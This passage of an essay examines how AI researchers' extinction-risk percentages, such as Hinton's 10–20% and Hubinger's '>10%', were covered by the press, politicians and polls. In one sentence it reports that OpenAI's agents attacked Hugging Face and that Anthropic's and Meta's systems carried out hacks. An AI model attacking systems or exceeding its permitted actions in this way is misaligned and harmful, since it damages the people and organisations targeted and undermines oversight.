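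Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as misinformation and bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms in any case.

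These results are good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both subjects. They are weaker evidence about a parliamentary committee or a newspaper, which may have time for only one. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the kind of story rather than the speaker or the use of a percentage, so their experiments can't show the added effect of a laureate giving a number.

### December 2024: the "shortened" odds

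In December 2024 the BBC asked Hinton whether he had changed his estimate of one in ten, and he answered "Not really, 10 to 20." The Guardian still ran a headline saying that he had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity.

The headline writer had some grounds for this. In betting terms, 10% is 9 to 1 and 20% is 4 to 1, so adding 20% to the range does shorten the odds. When Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who was guest-editing the programme, remarked that the figure was going up, Hinton replied, "If anything." Readers of the headline would have thought he had recently become more worried, but he had given METR the same range six months earlier, to a smaller audience.

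Reporters can treat any change in a scientist's estimate as news, even if she has learned nothing since the last one, whereas repeating that a risk is serious gives them no new story. Christiano says his own estimate swings from day to day, so a reporter who called him every morning could have written that catastrophe was becoming more likely and, a day later, less likely.

Hinton had also received his Nobel Prize that month, so the prize may have drawn more of the attention than the percentage did. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), broadcast two weeks later, the presenter Meghna Chakrabarti began with his Nobel and Turing awards. She told listeners that because of his position, "your ears perk up" when he says AI could destroy humanity. Her introduction mentioned "a chance" of this but no figure. She wanted to discuss his research first so that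 people would take his predictions more seriously.

The prize also drew criticism from a writer for the technology newsletter Disconnect, who was "stunned" by it and argued that Hinton's perspective was very unhelpful for dealing with the harm AI does to workers and society. He associated Hinton's warnings with science fiction, and that objection would apply equally if Hinton had never given a percentage.

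"My main mission now is to warn people how dangerous AI could be," Hinton says in the 2026 documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, according to New York Theater's review. He also tells the filmmakers that his reputation makes him a spokesman, Știrile ProTV reports in *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

### September 2026: a resignation and a reply

When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no percentage. The post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

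The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his reply that he personally thought the probability was ">10% within the next decade". International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* cites a BBC count of more than 10 million views for that post.

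The post without a number therefore seems to have had about ten times as many views as the post with one. The comparison is rough, because the two counts may come from different days and many people read Hubinger's figure in the news instead. But it shows that a warning can spread very widely without a percentage.

Axios nevertheless wrote that Hubinger made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive". He may have, but he did more than give a number. While still working for Anthropic, he confirmed what a departing colleague had said and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Readers might have been just as alarmed if he had written "a serious chance" instead of 10%.

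Some outlets changed Hubinger's estimate within a day or so. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, named the wrong researcher and shortened the period, although the summary below it correctly gave Hubinger's name and the next decade. The shorter period more than doubled the yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year.

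The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, left out "more than" from Hubinger's estimate. The summary added that the figure applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in the post CBS News quoted. With that condition, 10% is the risk if people fail to take precautions, and Hubinger's estimate of the actual risk could be much lower. He did write in a follow-up that current models posed a low risk. He feared superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

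Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* added that the chance was "just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". The joke gives American football fans a sense of scale, since they know that unlikely teams sometimes qualify. But Hubinger's 10% isn't based on any record comparable to the many seasons of results used to set odds on the New York Jets.

On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about the prediction on *Newsnight*, and he said that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Derbyshire repeated his answer, he said "Yes", and she replied, "Wow… oh my God." When she asked how AI could kill everyone, he first said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating, and gave examples only when she insisted.

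Derbyshire brought the number to the interview herself, so she must have known it already. She had just learned that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, found it reasonable, and his agreement may have shocked her more than the figure did. Still, a vaguer question about "some risk" would probably not have produced the same reaction.

One viewer wrote that things were getting real when presenters started breaking character. Others blamed the technology industry's leaders or asked whether anybody in power would wake up. The Poke, a humour website, chose these comments for effect, so they can't show what most viewers thought. But they are examples of how people can take a presenter's alarm as a sign of danger, even though the only new evidence about AI that Derbyshire had after the interview was what Hinton had told her.

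The press didn't need percentages to cover AI risk that week either. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano, who had once published separate percentages for several kinds of catastrophe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### What people hear in "10%"

Axios describes AI researchers as speaking "a probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people. When researchers give a p(doom) of 10%, they can mean that they are hugely uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Other people compare the figure with the risks they accept from aeroplanes, medicines and nuclear reactors, where 10% would be intolerable. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance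 of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

The two groups understand the number differently, but the public's alarm isn't a mistake. If one flight in ten crashes, an airline that makes 100 flights should expect about ten crashes. Suppose instead that engineers are 90% sure a new design is sound, and that every aircraft of that design will crash if they are wrong. The airline will then have either no crashes or 100. A passenger boarding one flight faces a 10% risk in both cases, so she has the same reason not to fly.

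The difference matters for what people should do next. Inspecting the new design might show that it is safe, which would reduce the 10% to almost nothing. If engineers already know from experience that one flight in ten crashes, another inspection won't remove the risk. Hubinger's 10% is more like the doubt about a new design, so it is a reason to do more research before going ahead, as well as a reason for alarm.

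### Guesswork or marketing

A writer for Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, compared the percentages to late-night talk in a student dormitory. He complained that researchers were assigning probabilities to things they had no framework for, and joked that some of them probably chose 27% just to stand out. He also agreed with Marcus that most people in AI who fear extinction know very little about the fields they imagine it will come from. A biologist, for example, would know more about whether an engineered virus could kill everyone.

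The writer thought extinction was "a very real risk" but that focusing on it was a wildly unhelpful way to think about AI. He suggested worrying about an AI that takes over the electricity grid of the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out. Marcus, whom he quoted, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called his account of the companies disconcerting and plausible. Both rejected the numbers but still took the researchers' fears seriously.

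Others suspected a commercial motive. Axios reports that many saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that she was shocked and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Talking Points Memo's writer saw left-leaning critics of AI immediately dismiss the warnings as an attempt to scare people.

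The warnings have been explained both as a blunder and as marketing, but marketing doesn't fit all the facts. Telling investors that the product might kill them and that the company has no plan to prevent it is an unusual way to sell shares, although it does suggest that the product is powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and wrote that executives tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Outsiders can't easily check these insiders' claims, but Coxon was leaving the company he was accusing.

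Critics had already suspected the Statement on AI Risk of being marketing, though it gave no probability. Marketing is a weak explanation for Hinton's estimate, since he no longer works for an AI company. But he makes such claims more believable when others repeat them. Axios defended Hubinger's position by noting that influential people had held similar views for years. It cited Hinton's 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly."

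Someone reading these four figures together would reasonably find Hubinger's view less eccentric than it sounded, but the figures are not independent estimates of the same thing. Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within a decade, while things can go really badly without killing everybody. Hinton has also said that he takes other people's opinions into account, so he agrees with them partly because he listened to them.

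### What the laureates told politicians

Politicians mostly heard the laureates' warnings without the percentages. Bengio testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, after ABC had published his 20% estimate earlier that month. In his prepared statement, he discussed how soon human-level AI might arrive, perhaps within years, and what governments should do about it. The statement doesn't appear to include a probability of catastrophe.

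In August 2024 Hinton and Bengio signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig also signed. They acknowledged that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but said the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing. This is a version of Bengio's threshold argument, and it doesn't give a percentage.

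LeCun campaigned against the bill on X. He argued that legislators should regulate the uses of AI rather than research and development, and that making developers liable for other people's misuse would stop companies releasing open-source models. He also dismissed existential risk as an illusion that a few think tanks were promoting. California's politicians heard from two Turing laureates who supported the bill and one who opposed it, none of whom gave a percentage.

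The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He also criticised it for covering models according to their size and cost, when smaller ones might be dangerous too. Newsom wanted evidence about AI systems, which a p(doom) from Hinton wouldn't have supplied, so the lack of one can't explain the veto.

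Hinton discussed AI with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in November 2025. tportal's *Nove crne prognoze 'kuma AI-a'* reported mainly his comments on unemployment and on robots making it easier for powerful countries to invade weaker ones. On extinction, the article repeated his 2023 remark that it was "not inconceivable". This phrase, which gave no number, was still in use more than two years later, even though he had since given several percentages.

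By September 2026 Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios reported that he was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" the following week. The figures may have helped him attract senators to the briefing, because they were widely reported, but he had been working on the subject with Hinton since the previous year.

President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings that month without discussing any probability. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Neither that argument nor Hinton's reply in his *Guardian* interview depended on whether the risk was 1% or 10%. Hinton said that oil and asbestos companies would have liked to regulate themselves too, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on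 cigarette packets.

Hinton's main proposal to governments doesn't depend on his 10% figure either. He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, to which companies would have to give "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. It is reasonable to ask companies for such evidence, even though he has none for his own figure, because they are exposing the public to the risk and many of a model's effects can be tested in advance. Such tests would work less well for extinction, because a trial can't include a few extinctions from which to estimate the risk.

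### What polls can show

Many Americans were already worried about AI before Bengio and Hinton gave their figures. In a YouGov poll in April 2023, 46% said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. A Reuters/Ipsos poll the following month found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation, while 22% disagreed. The results differ partly because a threat to civilisation is a broader idea than the end of humanity. By the second poll, Hinton had left Google and started giving warnings, so his name may have influenced the answers, but his percentage could not have because he had not yet given one.

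There don't seem to be published polls in which comparable groups were asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after September 2026. Even a large increase in concern between two such polls would be hard to attribute to Hubinger's or Hinton's 10%, because people had plenty of other new reasons to worry. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta admitted within weeks that their own systems had carried out hacks. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had also signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

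People can oppose a data centre because it raises their electricity bill, so votes against data centres do not necessarily show that the public shares Hinton's feelings. Tom's Guide treats the votes as a sign that it does, since 37 measures to restrict data centre construction had passed and only one to support it. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before the extinction debate reached them.

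### Experiments on uncertainty and disagreement

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together in the news. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether people trust a number less when told it is uncertain. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, had 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, on its own, with a numerical range, or with a written statement that it was uncertain.

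People noticed the uncertainty, but a range reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. This suggests that Hinton loses little trust by saying "10% to 20%" instead of a single figure, and perhaps rather more by adding that it is a wild guess.

The comparison has limits. Statisticians count or sample unemployed people and can calculate how far off their figure might be, so giving a range shows competence. Hinton's range isn't based on such a calculation. All the participants also saw a number, so the experiments can't show whether he would be more or less credible if he gave none.

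Public disagreement between the laureates may matter more than uncertainty in any one estimate. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, found in a survey experiment that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. If AI policy is similar, LeCun can weaken support for regulation by being a well-known expert who disagrees, without persuading people that the risk is near zero.

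The way journalists present a disagreement can also make it look larger. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling the statements most experts agreed on from those that divided the panel.

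Viewers who see an interview with Hinton followed by one with LeCun may conclude that AI researchers either expect disaster or rule it out. Researchers are divided, so showing both men isn't false balance in the usual sense, but the typical answer in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% or 10%. A percentage can help here, because Hinton's 10% to 20% sounds much closer to that typical answer than "AI could kill us all" does.

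### Respectable or unscientific

Most of the respect that AI risk gained seems to have come from who was speaking rather than from the figures they gave. Sunak took the subject seriously when the laureates had signed only a one-sentence statement, Bengio got his Senate hearing without citing 20%, and Chakrabarti recommended Hinton to her listeners because of his prizes. Supporters of giving a number can still argue that a laureate's percentage made AI risk respectable. Their best evidence is that Axios used Hinton's estimate to show that Hubinger's was not a slip or a stunt. A figure from a Nobel laureate also gave later speakers something to cite and made it easier for a cautious person to say "10%" in public.

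The rival claim is that the percentages made the field look unscientific. They certainly gave critics a better target. A critic who called the warnings science fiction no longer had to explain what was wrong with the arguments, and could attack the number instead. Jensen Huang and Talking Points Memo both asked where the number comes from, which is a fair question with no satisfying answer.

Still, the damage looks smaller than this claim suggests. Critics already called the warnings speculative and self-interested in 2023, when the best-known one contained no number. In 2026 Talking Points Memo's writer ridiculed the percentages but still believed that AI companies were building something dangerous. The numbers seem to have reduced an unjustified confidence in people's ability to predict extinction more than they reduced the belief that AI can do serious harm.

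These cases cannot show how much the percentage contributed on its own. Hinton gave his December 2024 figure just after his Nobel Prize. Hubinger gave his after a summer of real attacks by AI agents, in reply to a post that was already spreading, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If any one of these circumstances had been absent, the coverage might have been quite different.

An experiment could separate at least the effect of the number from that of the speaker's prestige. Researchers would show each participant one of four versions of the same warning, chosen at random. The warning would come from either a Nobel laureate or an unnamed researcher, and would use either the phrase "a 10% chance" or "a serious risk". Participants would then say whether they thought science supported the warning. If roughly half said yes, researchers would need about 3,100 participants to have an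 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect of the number, averaged over both speakers. They would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting whether the number adds five points more when a laureate gives it, which is more than Hoes and Gilardi had in all three of their experiments.
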